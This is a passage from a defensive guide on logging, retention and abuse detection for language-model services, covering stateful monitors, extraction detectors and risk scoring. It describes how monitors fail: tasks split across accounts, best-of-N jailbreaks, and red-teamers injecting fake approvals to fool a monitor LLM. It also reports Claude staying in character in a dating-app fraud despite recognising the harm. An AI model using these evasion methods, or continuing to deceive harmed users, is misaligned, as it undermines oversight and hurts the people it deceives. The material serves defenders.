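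| Parameters and error codes | Metadata | Whether someone was testing what a key could do |
| Token counts | Metadata | What the abuse cost, and how much text the sender received |
| Classifier scores | Metadata | How close each request came to the threshold |
| Versions of the filter and standing instructions | Metadata | Which rules applied at the time |
| IDs of retrieved documents | Metadata | Where a hidden instruction came from |
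| Tool calls | Both | What the model did outside the conversation |
| Prompt | Content | What the sender asked for |
| Output | Content | What the sender obtained |

The log should hold an ID for the API key and never the key itself, because anyone who found the key in the log could use the account.

Logging a classifier's raw score is more useful than logging a yes-or-no flag. If the travel agency lowers its threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 after an attack, it can find earlier requests that scored between the two, even if it didn't keep their text. It needs the classifier's version too, because last month's version might have given the same request a different score. OWASP also recommends logging every change to the model, its instructions and its filters. Without that record, the agency couldn't tell whether a sudden rise in flags came from a new attack or from that morning's filter update.

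For applications that retrieve documents, OWASP recommends recording the ID of each passage the model received and a hash of its text. A second log should record who added or changed each document. If a hidden instruction makes an agency's chatbot leak a passport number, the agency can use these logs to find the page that contained the instruction and the upload that added it. Logging hashes instead of the passages avoids making another copy of confidential documents.

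For each tool call, the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man advises recording the tool's name, its parameters, whether a person approved the call and how much data it returned. The amount of data shows, for example, whether an email search returned two messages or 20,000. Some models also write out their reasoning, but OWASP warns that this text is one more output and may not reflect how the model reached its decision. Investigators should rely on inputs, outputs and actions.

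One case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report required both metadata and content. Metadata was enough to trace an account's logins to proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. But the account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and Anthropic needed the content to see that one of them had used Claude to draft a grant application for work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

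### Why logging must be on before the attack

Requests can't be logged after the fact, and some credential thieves check whether logging is on. The security company Sysdig found criminals using stolen credentials to reach language models hosted in the cloud. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, lists the incident as case AML.CS0030 in its ATLAS database.

According to PromptRiskDB's *LLM Jacking*, which reproduces the case, the thieves tested stolen keys in bulk with a tool. They then sent requests with an impossible length limit of −1. An "access denied" error would have meant that the credentials could not use the model. To help avoid detection, they also called a function that reports whether prompt logging is on. Afterwards they set up a proxy through which they could sell access, potentially costing the victim thousands of dollars a day.

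A log of completed prompts and answers would miss both of these tests, so a service should also record failed requests, their parameters and every attempt to read or change the logging settings.

OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs by default, but an Amazon Bedrock customer that wants its own record of prompts and responses has to turn on logging. A deployer on either service should keep a log on a server that its model credentials can't control. Otherwise, someone who steals credentials with enough permissions can turn off the logging, or at least see when the defender turns it on.

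### Normal and heightened logging

In the normal state, a service can protect its customers' privacy by recording metadata for every request and content only for flagged ones. In a heightened state, it records much more, but only for the keys and accounts under suspicion. OWASP recommends this kind of targeted increase and advises teams to plan their responses before an attack.

A confirmed key leak should trigger the heightened state, as should a cluster of high scores on related accounts, an unexplained tool call or a credible warning from outside. A single flag is too little, because most flags are false alarms. The service then takes four steps:

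1. It stops the automatic deletion of existing records for the suspect accounts. This comes first because a flagged prompt from 29 days ago may disappear tomorrow.
2. It records the full content of new requests from those accounts.
3. It saves a snapshot of the standing instructions, filter rules, thresholds and model version. It must also save the original outputs, because a model can answer the same prompt differently the next time.
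4. It copies the evidence to storage that uses separate credentials and blocks deletion until a set date.

To make tampering visible, the service can chain the records together:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), record(n))

H is a hash function, and each record's hash h(n) depends on the previous record's hash. If someone edits record 500, the hashes of that record and every later one no longer match. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so OWASP recommends signing each record and having an independent service certify the time. This proves that nobody has changed a record since it was signed, but not that the record was correct when the software wrote it.

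The engineer on call should be able to start heightened logging alone, since evidence may expire while people arrange a meeting. A second person, such as the company's privacy officer, should then approve it within a day. Heightened logging should end automatically after a fixed period, such as 14 days, unless both people renew it. When it ends, the service should delete any content that the investigation doesn't need. Deletion matters most with stolen keys, because the rightful owner's requests arrive on the same key as the thief's.

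The storage needed is modest. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. At about 4 bytes per token, the text of one request takes 10 kilobytes (KB), and its metadata might take another 2 KB. The service keeps metadata for 90 days. It flags 1% of requests and keeps their text for 30 days. During an attack, suspect keys account for 5% of traffic and heightened logging lasts 14 days.

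| State | Records | Calculation | Storage |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Normal | Metadata for all requests | 10 million × 2 KB × 90 | 1,800 GB |
| Normal | Text of flagged requests | 100,000 × 10 KB × 30 | 30 GB |
| Heightened, extra | Full text from suspect keys | 500,000 × 10 KB × 14 | 70 GB |
| Heightened, extra | Protected copy of that text | Same again | 70 GB |
| Heightened, extra | Protected copy of suspect keys' metadata | 5% of 1,800 GB | 90 GB |
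| Heightened, extra | Protected copy of all flagged text | Same as above | 30 GB |

The heightened state adds 260 gigabytes (GB) to the normal 1,830 GB, or about 14%. The full text of every request for 30 days would take only 3,000 GB, which fits on one hard disk. Logs of agent requests can take far more space, because agent software often resends the whole history at every step. At 100,000 tokens per request, the text would take 40 times as much space, but the service can avoid most of that by storing each message once and referring to it by its hash.

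Since storage is cheap, the main reason to keep less is privacy.

### The case for zero data retention

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider has no text to search when an attack is discovered. Customers have good reasons to want ZDR. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* summarises the concerns of more than 100 customers Anthropic consulted, including large US banks. Many work with privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, under rules that restrict who may see them. These customers want their own trained staff to do any human review of flagged exchanges. A provider that stores their data also becomes another vendor they must disclose to their own clients and add to their contracts.

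Stored data can also be stolen or demanded by a court. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that a court in The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it had never stored their data.

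Providers still keep some data under zero data retention (ZDR). Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its usage policy. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Coverage also depends on the product. Anthropic's ZDR covers the Messages API, which carries ordinary requests, but not the Console, the website where developers manage their accounts (*API and data retention*).

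### How abusers used zero data retention

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through US infrastructure to get around the regional block and used a zero-data-retention (ZDR) service to hide the content.

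The platform's developers had also used Claude to help build it, through resellers and fake accounts outside the ZDR channel. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through companies with ZDR.

This is good evidence that determined abusers seek out ZDR, but it doesn't show that retention would have stopped them. The classifier blocked the original request in real time, which requires no stored text. The operator also returned through consumer accounts, where Anthropic retains conversations.

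Retention is more clearly useful for finding projects that nobody has flagged. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could have had harmful uses. Anthropic concludes that safe access to its models in biology requires some data retention and checks on who the users are. It had already made retention compulsory for its strongest models, so it had an interest in defending the policy.

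### Current retention terms

Anthropic completed an internal report in March 2026 on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A new data retention rule took effect on 9 June for its "Covered Models", which now include versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days, and longer if they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it, according to its *Covered Models*. Under its general policy, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to the DeepLearning.AI comparison. Older Claude models remain available with zero data retention (ZDR).

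Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the rule by citing attacks that show up only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. If each variation independently had a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 300 would work is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

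A provider could often spot this attack without keeping text, from a run of high scores on one API key. The case for keeping text is stronger when an attack is split into tasks that each look harmless and score low. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

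Many companies declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to the DeepLearning.AI comparison. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic has since let eligible customers use Fable with ZDR for their own internal applications, as a temporary arrangement.

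The rule also applies on other companies' clouds. The table shows what a ZDR customer without that exemption must do to use a Covered Model. The data processor is the company that handles the data on the customer's behalf.

| Platform | What the customer must do | Data processor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, direct or on Amazon's cloud | Turn on retention for the workspace | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Turn on retention and data sharing | Amazon |
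| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Turn on retention | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Set up a separate Azure subscription with retention | Anthropic |

Under Amazon's terms, a customer that chooses the required setting on Bedrock instructs AWS, Amazon's cloud division, to retain its data and share it with model providers as they require. Anthropic, however, states that data retained on Bedrock stays in AWS. A customer for whom the difference matters should get a written answer from both companies.

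OpenAI still offers zero data retention (ZDR) for its frontier models to eligible customers, but it reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for specific models and customers with advance written notice. It would then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs.

### Ways to keep less text

Keeping only metadata and scores is the most private option that still leaves a record. A provider can use them to notice odd patterns and link accounts, but it can't check whether a flag was a false alarm, find out what an attacker obtained, or run a better classifier on old outputs.

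The Isle of Man's Centre suggests storing a hash of each prompt or a version with personal details masked. A hash can show whether someone sent a known attack word for word, but changing one character produces a different hash. Someone with access to the hashes could recover short prompts by guessing, so the service should use a secret key to compute them. A masked prompt remains readable, though masking software will miss some names and secrets.

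A service can also save text only for requests that its classifier flags. This protects most customers, but many of the saved requests will be innocent, and the text of any abusive request the classifier misses won't be saved.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system that lets software, but not the company's staff, read stored text. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* describes OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, based on OpenAI's guide for developers. The system encrypts any exchange that a classifier refers to it or that it selects as a sample, then writes it to the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer must keep it for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of the records, but if the customer manages its own encryption key, OpenAI can't decrypt them with OpenAI's key alone. Automated systems look for patterns across related exchanges. If they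 raise an alert, the customer gets all of it, but OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November 2026. It analyses a rolling window of traffic, kept in storage that the customer can control, for signs of misuse and stolen credentials. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report without prompts or responses, and the customer's security team investigates. According to Pogorelec, staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations, and Anthropic doesn't train models or classifiers on them.

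Both systems still need software that can read the text. The DeepLearning.AI comparison notes that a company's systems may still be able to read data that it promises employees can't see. When the comparison appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or explained in detail how its software would gain access. OpenAI's guide has since partly explained how its software does this.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that ZDR shifts the work of investigation to the customer. Gogia adds that Private Safety Processing is not a forensic record. OpenAI's system saves only the exchanges it flags or samples, so a customer that wants to reconstruct an attack still needs its own log.

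Alerts that go to the customer work well when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key, but are much less useful when the customer is the abuser, or a reseller that doesn't want to lose the abuser's business. The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through such a reseller. In a case like that, OpenAI's staff would see an alert's category and severity, but they couldn't read what the account's users had written before deciding whether to close it.

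### Who may read the logs

People paste passwords, medical details and unreleased code into prompts, so a stolen log could do more damage than the attack it records. Before writing an entry, the service should mask anything that looks like a password or key. It should encrypt the content separately from the metadata, so that analysts can study traffic volumes without opening conversations. Metadata needs protection too, because network addresses and times can show where a person was and when they were working.

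By default, Anthropic's employees can't read the conversations retained for Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't change. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive a record of who looked at their data. A smaller deployer can approximate this by requiring an incident number for each search and having someone outside the security team check the access records monthly.

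Any AI system that reads the logs needs similar limits. The text it analyses may contain prompt injections, and OWASP warns that a defensive agent is a possible target. An agent that summarises flagged conversations should therefore have read-only access to the records for one case, and no tool that can send them elsewhere.

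## Deciding which flagged inputs are an attack

A busy service raises far more flags than people can read, and most are false. To find the attacks, a provider has to look at flags together, first within each account and then across accounts. It also has to rank what it finds, because reviewers can't look into everything on the same day.

### Ten thousand false flags a day

Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are abusive. Its filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it raises:

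100 × 0.95 = 95 true flags

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false flags

Only about one flag in 106 is a real attack. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, reviewing a day's flags takes about 336 hours, or a full working day for 42 people. Reviewers spend about three of those hours on real attacks.

For even half the flags to be correct, a provider would have to cut its filter's false positive rate to about one in 105,000. Real filters for difficult subjects have much higher rates. Alfano and colleagues set their Iris probe to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, and a filter that flagged 5% of harmless requests would raise about 500,000 false flags a day.

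### Counting flags by account

Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and that one account sends all 100 abusive requests. The filter flags about 95 of them. A harmless account averages 0.1 flags a day. Its chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%, and its chance of getting several is much smaller.

| Flags needed to mark an account | Harmless accounts marked per day |
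|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9,520 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.007 |

Marking an account only after five flags catches the attacker on the first day and wrongly marks a harmless account about once every 144 days, with no change to the filter. This works because the false flags are spread across 100,000 accounts, while the true ones are concentrated on one.

The attacker can undo this by opening 100 accounts and sending one abusive request and 99 harmless ones from each. About 95 of these accounts then have at least one flag, but so do roughly 9,500 harmless accounts. The five-flag rule finds none of the attacker's accounts, and a two-flag rule finds about nine of them along with about 460 harmless accounts.

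These figures assume that false flags are independent and that every harmless request has the same 0.1% chance of being flagged, whoever sends it. That isn't true of security researchers, whose legitimate work regularly looks like an attack. Suppose 50 of the accounts belong to such researchers and the filter wrongly flags 5% of their requests. Each researcher then gets about five false flags a day, and the five-flag rule marks about 28 of the 50. They produce only 250 of the day's 10,000 false flags, so the problem barely affects the overall false positive rate.

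The filter's misses aren't independent either. An attacker who has found wording that the filter misses will use it again, so the filter may catch none of the 100 requests instead of the expected 95.

Adding up scores instead of flags has a similar weakness. Some monitors score how harmful each message in a conversation seems, add up the scores, and stop the conversation when the total passes a limit. The total is useful only if scores tend to rise once an attack begins and don't rise in harmless conversations. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports a test in which such a monitor caught 12.11% of successful jailbreaks and flagged 15.1% of harmless conversations. A conversation it flagged was therefore slightly less likely to be an attack than one it didn't flag, and adding up more scores would not fix that.

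### Tracking what an account has obtained

An attacker can also divide a task among many sessions on one account. In a case Anthropic describes, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware. The safeguards were less consistent when the developer broke the work into smaller pieces and spread them over later sessions.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose tracking what the model has supplied and ignoring what the user claims to want, since anyone can invent a good reason. Experts first list the parts that each kind of attack needs. For a hotel burglary, these might be a floor plan, the guards' hours and a way past the locks. After each session, an LLM reads only the model's answers and marks each part as present (1) or absent (0). Magnet then combines the sessions with a logical OR, which keeps every 1 it has ever recorded:

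100 OR 000 OR 010 = 110

This account has two of the three parts. Magnet flags an account when the share of parts passes a chosen limit. Harmless sessions and repeats add nothing to the inventory, so an attacker can't hide the parts in ordinary conversation.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 histories. For a detector that judged each session alone, 96.2% of flags were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks. A detector that picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from the whole history caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. When the researchers repeated one session's messages 25 times, the 20-message detector's recall fell to 43%, compared with 66% for Magnet, because the copies displaced other evidence from the 20 messages it selected.

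The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories, of which Magnet wrongly flagged six harmless ones, or 3.6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 3,600 accounts at the provider in the example. Ordinary customers would probably trigger it less often, since some of the "harmless" histories were failed attacks. But the study covered only two kinds of harm. Magnet can also detect only attacks that an expert has already broken into parts, and it assumes that the attacker uses a single account.

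### A monitor that works across accounts

To catch an attacker with 100 accounts, a provider has to notice that requests from apparent strangers belong together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a monitor that does this while the requests come in. It is "stateful" because it keeps a memory of earlier traffic. For each new request x(t), it works as follows:

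1. A standard monitor, which is an LLM that reads one conversation at a time, gives the request a suspicion score s(t) between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the request and its conversation into e(t), a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares e(t) with the centre of every existing cluster of related requests, whichever accounts they came from. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the highest total marks the nearest cluster.
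4. If even that total is below a set limit, the monitor starts a new cluster with this request at its centre. Otherwise it adjusts the centre of the nearest cluster to take account of the request.
5. It stores the request and its score in the cluster's memory, leaving out duplicates.
6. If the request scores high, or the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions, a second LLM reads the request next to the most suspicious earlier entries. That LLM decides whether to allow or refuse it.
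7. In all other cases, the monitor allows the request.

In the sixth step, the monitor decides whether there is enough evidence by adding up the k highest scores in the cluster and comparing the sum with a threshold. It also requires k earlier entries above a minimum score, so one alarming request can't make up for a lack of others.

Suppose k is 3, the threshold is 1.5 and the minimum is 0.4. Three accounts have sent related requests that scored 0.6, 0.55 and 0.5. A standard monitor that refuses at 0.8 would have let all three through. The scores add up to 1.65, so the next request in the cluster goes to the second LLM. Its instructions are to treat similar steps in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session, not to refuse a request merely because it mentions a security flaw, and not to follow any instructions inside the evidence.

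Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as:

T(t) = O(1) + O(d × M(t) + M(t) log M(t)) + q(t) × C

O(…) means "grows in proportion to". The first term is the standard monitor's computation, which doesn't depend on the amount of earlier traffic. The second term covers comparing the request with the centre of each cluster and then sorting the results, where d is the length of the embedding and M(t) is the number of clusters. In the third term, C is the second LLM's computation, and q(t) is 1 if the request goes to that LLM and 0 if not.

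Comparing a request with cluster centres takes less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. With a million stored conversations, 1,000 clusters and embeddings of 1,000 numbers, it takes a million multiplications instead of a billion.

The researchers tested the monitor on 50 attacks, each of which split a hacking exercise across accounts. They mixed the attacks into records of harmless coding and web-browsing sessions, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and drew new harmless samples five times. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

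| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

In the larger test, the stateful monitor at a more sensitive setting caught 85.0% of attacks and refused 4.30% of harmless conversations. At the same catch rate, the standard monitor refused 9.01% of harmless conversations.

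The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. At the 99th percentile, which reflects the slowest cases, the attacker took 25.4 harmful steps before detection with the stateful monitor and 37.2 with the standard one. Some of this gain comes from missing fewer attacks, because a missed attack counted at its full length and the stateful monitor had higher recall in this comparison (85.0% versus 68.3%). The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic, because only the remaining requests had to wait for the second LLM.

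The monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. Even the larger test had about one harmful conversation in 100, compared with one abusive request in 100,000 in the earlier example. The false positive rates are also too high for automatic blocking. At 4.30%, the monitor would refuse about 1,170 of the 27,200 harmless conversations mixed with 272 harmful ones. It is more useful for choosing which groups of accounts a person should look at.

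Six red-teamers spent two months attacking successive versions of the system, with full access to the scores and clusters. They found that requests from one attack could land in neighbouring clusters, so the final version checks a set of related clusters instead of one. They also found that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers removed duplicates and sent only the most suspicious entries to the second LLM.

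The red-teamers' work also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop them try many variants and leave traces in several sessions, even if they change accounts. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that automated search can defeat a filter that judges single requests, but that the search triggers many flags before it succeeds. AISI concluded that providers should also monitor traffic in batches.

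### Detecting extraction from harmless traffic alone

Illicit distillation is a different problem because its requests may be harmless. A request for a worked algebra solution, for example, gets a low suspicion score however many accounts send it. The provider can instead look for a change in the overall mix of requests.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested a detector that needs no examples of attacks. It embeds every request in a window of 1,500, which may come from one account or many, and compares them with a batch of past requests that the provider believes to be harmless. The comparison uses a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

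MMD² = average similarity within the past batch + average similarity within the window − 2 × average similarity between the two

The similarity of two requests is close to 1 if their embeddings are near each other and close to 0 if they are far apart. The result is the average similarity within the past batch plus the average within the window, minus twice the average between the two groups. If both groups contain the same mix of topics, all three averages are about equal, say 0.3, and the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If half the window consists of similar mathematics problems, the average within the window might rise to 0.5 while the other two stay at 0.3, which gives 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.2.

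To set the threshold, the detector compares 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and takes the value that 95% of the results fall below. It then compares each new window with 20 harmless batches and raises an alarm if the average result exceeds the threshold. The researchers measured false alarms in 0.3% of harmless windows, fewer than the 5% that a 95% cut-off might suggest, probably because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the single comparisons that set the threshold.

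They tested it on 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, drawn from four extraction methods:

| Attacker's share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---:|---:|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The best of six rival methods caught 70.5% of attacks at a 5% share, but it also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows. The MMD detector works much better with large windows. On five of the combinations, it caught 74.4% of attacks at a 5% share with 1,500 requests per window, but only 1.2% with 100.

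The detector also depends on clean reference data. When attack requests made up 1% of the supposedly harmless pool, its recall at a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5%, it flagged 62.7% of harmless windows. A provider that has been under attack for months without noticing may already have a contaminated pool.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) ran the same kind of test on real chatbot conversations. The threshold was meant to give 1% false alarms but gave 11.6%. Real users are less independent than random samples from a pool. Hundreds of students may ask about the same problem before a homework deadline, and a company's evaluation scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. An extraction campaign therefore stands out only if it is more distinctive than any group of ordinary users that week.

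Khilar's remedy is to set thresholds from whole past weeks, which keep those groups intact. The most robust of Khilar's own detectors looks for accounts whose topics shift in the same direction. In tests on 17 weeks of traffic not used to design it, the detector caught every campaign built from a standard set of mathematics problems, with about 2% false alarms. But attackers made up 14–50% of the accounts in those tests. Khilar found no usable detector when their share was 2.5% or less, and 50 attacking accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05%.

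These detectors also can't distinguish extraction from honest testing. In Khilar's tests, a customer who ran a set of benchmark questions from ten accounts looked the same as a distiller. A reseller that passes on real customers' requests may be impossible to detect from the text alone, because the requests are ordinary. Khilar therefore recommends using alarms to flag cases for human review.

An alarm can be quite a good guide to which accounts are part of a campaign. When another of Khilar's detectors raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but it flagged only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. Payment or network records can help find the rest. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered 96–100% of all the campaign's accounts, but this test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size.

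### When every exchange looks innocent

All the methods above start from the text of requests or answers. In April 2026, Anthropic found a fraud in which the text of any one exchange showed almost no sign of it. A China-based studio had built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human, and used Claude to play many of the people on them. Users paid to keep chatting. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages.

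The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, which customers may legitimately build. No exchange showed that the user believed they were talking to a human, or that they were paying for the conversation. Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, such as when a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character.

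About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio hired for video calls and other things that Claude couldn't do. This made the apps more convincing, since a user who doubted one profile could meet a real person behind another.

An investigator can see the deception by looking at the conversations alongside the rest of the operation. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps. Its documentation described an interface that appeared only while an app store was reviewing the app. Other parts of the software generated fake "likes" and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. Most of the accounts were also linked to proxy networks, a link Anthropic can detect without judging the conversations.

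The stateful monitor would probably have missed this fraud. It could have grouped the personas' similar conversations, but it escalates a cluster only if several entries have at least moderate suspicion scores. It would not escalate even a thousand conversations with scores near zero. A provider needs another reason to investigate, such as thousands of similar personas run by one operator through accounts that appear unrelated.

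Anthropic found the same difficulty with a Russian procurement manager who used Claude to get around export controls. The manager's requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers were all mundane. But in briefings to a director, also written with Claude, the manager stated outright that the aim was to evade European trade controls. An investigator who reads only flagged requests may miss a single document that shows the purpose of hundreds of harmless-looking ones.

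### How investigators rate risk

Once investigators have found real abuse, they have to decide which cases matter most. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

| Part | Points | What it covers |
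|---|---:|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear intent, skill, links to known attackers, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How much the model could help, and how easily its interface allows automation |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible harm from the model's part in the operation |

Guru and colleagues add these factors, whereas security teams often multiply them because an attack with no chance of success carries no risk. If an inexperienced user accidentally gets a coding agent to produce a self-spreading exploit, for example, the factors might score 0, 30 and 20. Adding them gives 50, while multiplying them gives zero even though a dangerous program now exists. Multiplying would also give zero for Guru and colleagues' other example, an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim yet. The total is therefore a measure of how much attention a case deserves,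 not a prediction of whether an attack will succeed.

Some traditional signs of a dangerous attacker were weak, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The number of different attack techniques correlated with the risk score at only 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and technical skill correlated with the rest of the score at 0.28. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether attackers used the chat interface, the API or a coding agent also made no clear difference.

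The accounts' requests were more informative. The strongest sign of a dangerous account was asking for help with lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network the attacker has already entered. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Asking for help with writing malware was far more common, at 560 accounts, but was a weaker sign.

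The highest-risk attacker, a state-sponsored espionage group, had a risk score of 100 and used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack with little human help. Reviewers should therefore look at how an account connects its requests, as well as at its worst single request.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts and knew a lot about them. The study helps to rank attackers, but it included no honest security researchers, so it can't show how well the same signs would separate attackers from them.

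### A severity table for the review queue

A smaller provider or a deployer can use a simpler score based on the same principle. A responder gives each case (an account or a group of linked accounts) 0 to 3 points in each row and adds up the points.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm sought | None apparent | Breaks the rules but hurts few people | Fraud, theft or break-ins | Mass casualties or attacks on vital services |
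| Signs of success | Model refused or filter blocked everything | General information | Working code or usable instructions | Use against real victims |
| Scale | One request | Many requests from one account | Several linked accounts | Large network or many victims |
| Persistence | Stopped after a refusal | Reworded the request | Continued for days | Returned after a ban |

The burglar who used the travel agency's chat to get instructions for a hotel's locks over ten messages might score 6 (2 + 2 + 1 + 1). The dating-app network would score about 10 (2 + 3 + 3 + 2).

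A team could leave cases with totals of 0–3 to automatic rules, review those with 4–6 within a day and review those with 7 or more immediately. It should then adjust these limits to the number of cases it can review. Any case with 3 points for harm should go to a specialist, whatever its total.

The blocked grant application for chikungunya research shows why that exception matters. At first it would have scored only 3 + 0 + 0 + 0, since the filter had stopped it. Anthropic investigated anyway and found the platform behind it. The platform had dozens of users and its operator came back after the ban, so the case would then score 9 or more. Anthropic doesn't claim that the researchers meant harm, so the first row has to cover what the help could be used for as well as what the user says they want.

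Authorised work can get the same score in the table as an attack. A security researcher who tests a client's network every day might score 7, and so might an attacker who kept trying to break in for a week. A reviewer has to check who the customer is and whether they have permission to test the target. The provider should record the answer so that the same researcher isn't queued for review again the next day. It can also judge later flags against what is normal for that kind of customer.

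Reviewers should receive cases rather than single flags. A useful case file opens with the most suspicious exchanges and identifies the rule or cluster that grouped them. It also includes some of the account's ordinary traffic, the model's answers and any links to other accounts. If the customer has zero data retention, its own staff may have to read the text.

Some cases need a person even if their score is low:

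- The system can't tell whether a request is an attack or defensive work, and a wrong decision would cut off a customer.
- Linked accounts together show a pattern that none of them shows alone.
- An outsider, such as a victim or another provider, has reported the account.
- The monitor's evidence contains text that tries to influence the monitor.

During red-teaming of the stateful monitor, attackers added fake approvals and classifier results to their prompts. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which they did this (82%), so a provider can't rely on a second LLM to notice every attempt.

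Reviewers should also read a small random sample of accounts with no flags, since nothing else in the queue shows what the filter misses. The sample gives only a rough estimate of how much abuse goes unflagged. If 100 of 100,000 accounts are abusive, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one of them, and a reviewer may not recognise it.

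## Finding and revoking stolen API keys

Some accounts in a provider's review queue belong to honest customers whose API keys someone else is using. The provider should disable the stolen key but keep the account open so the owner can switch to a new key.

The owner's normal traffic is often the best evidence that an API key was stolen, because it usually continues alongside the thief's. For example, a travel agency's server might keep sending questions about refunds while the same key sends long programming tasks from an unfamiliar network. An abusive customer could fake this pattern and claim to be a victim, so the provider should check whether other customers' keys have been used from the same network address as the suspicious requests.

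### How keys leak

Thieves find many keys in public code. Even if a developer deletes a published key, the repository keeps the old version of the code. Heaton (2026), in *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key*, points out that copies also remain in caches and with anyone who has already taken the key.
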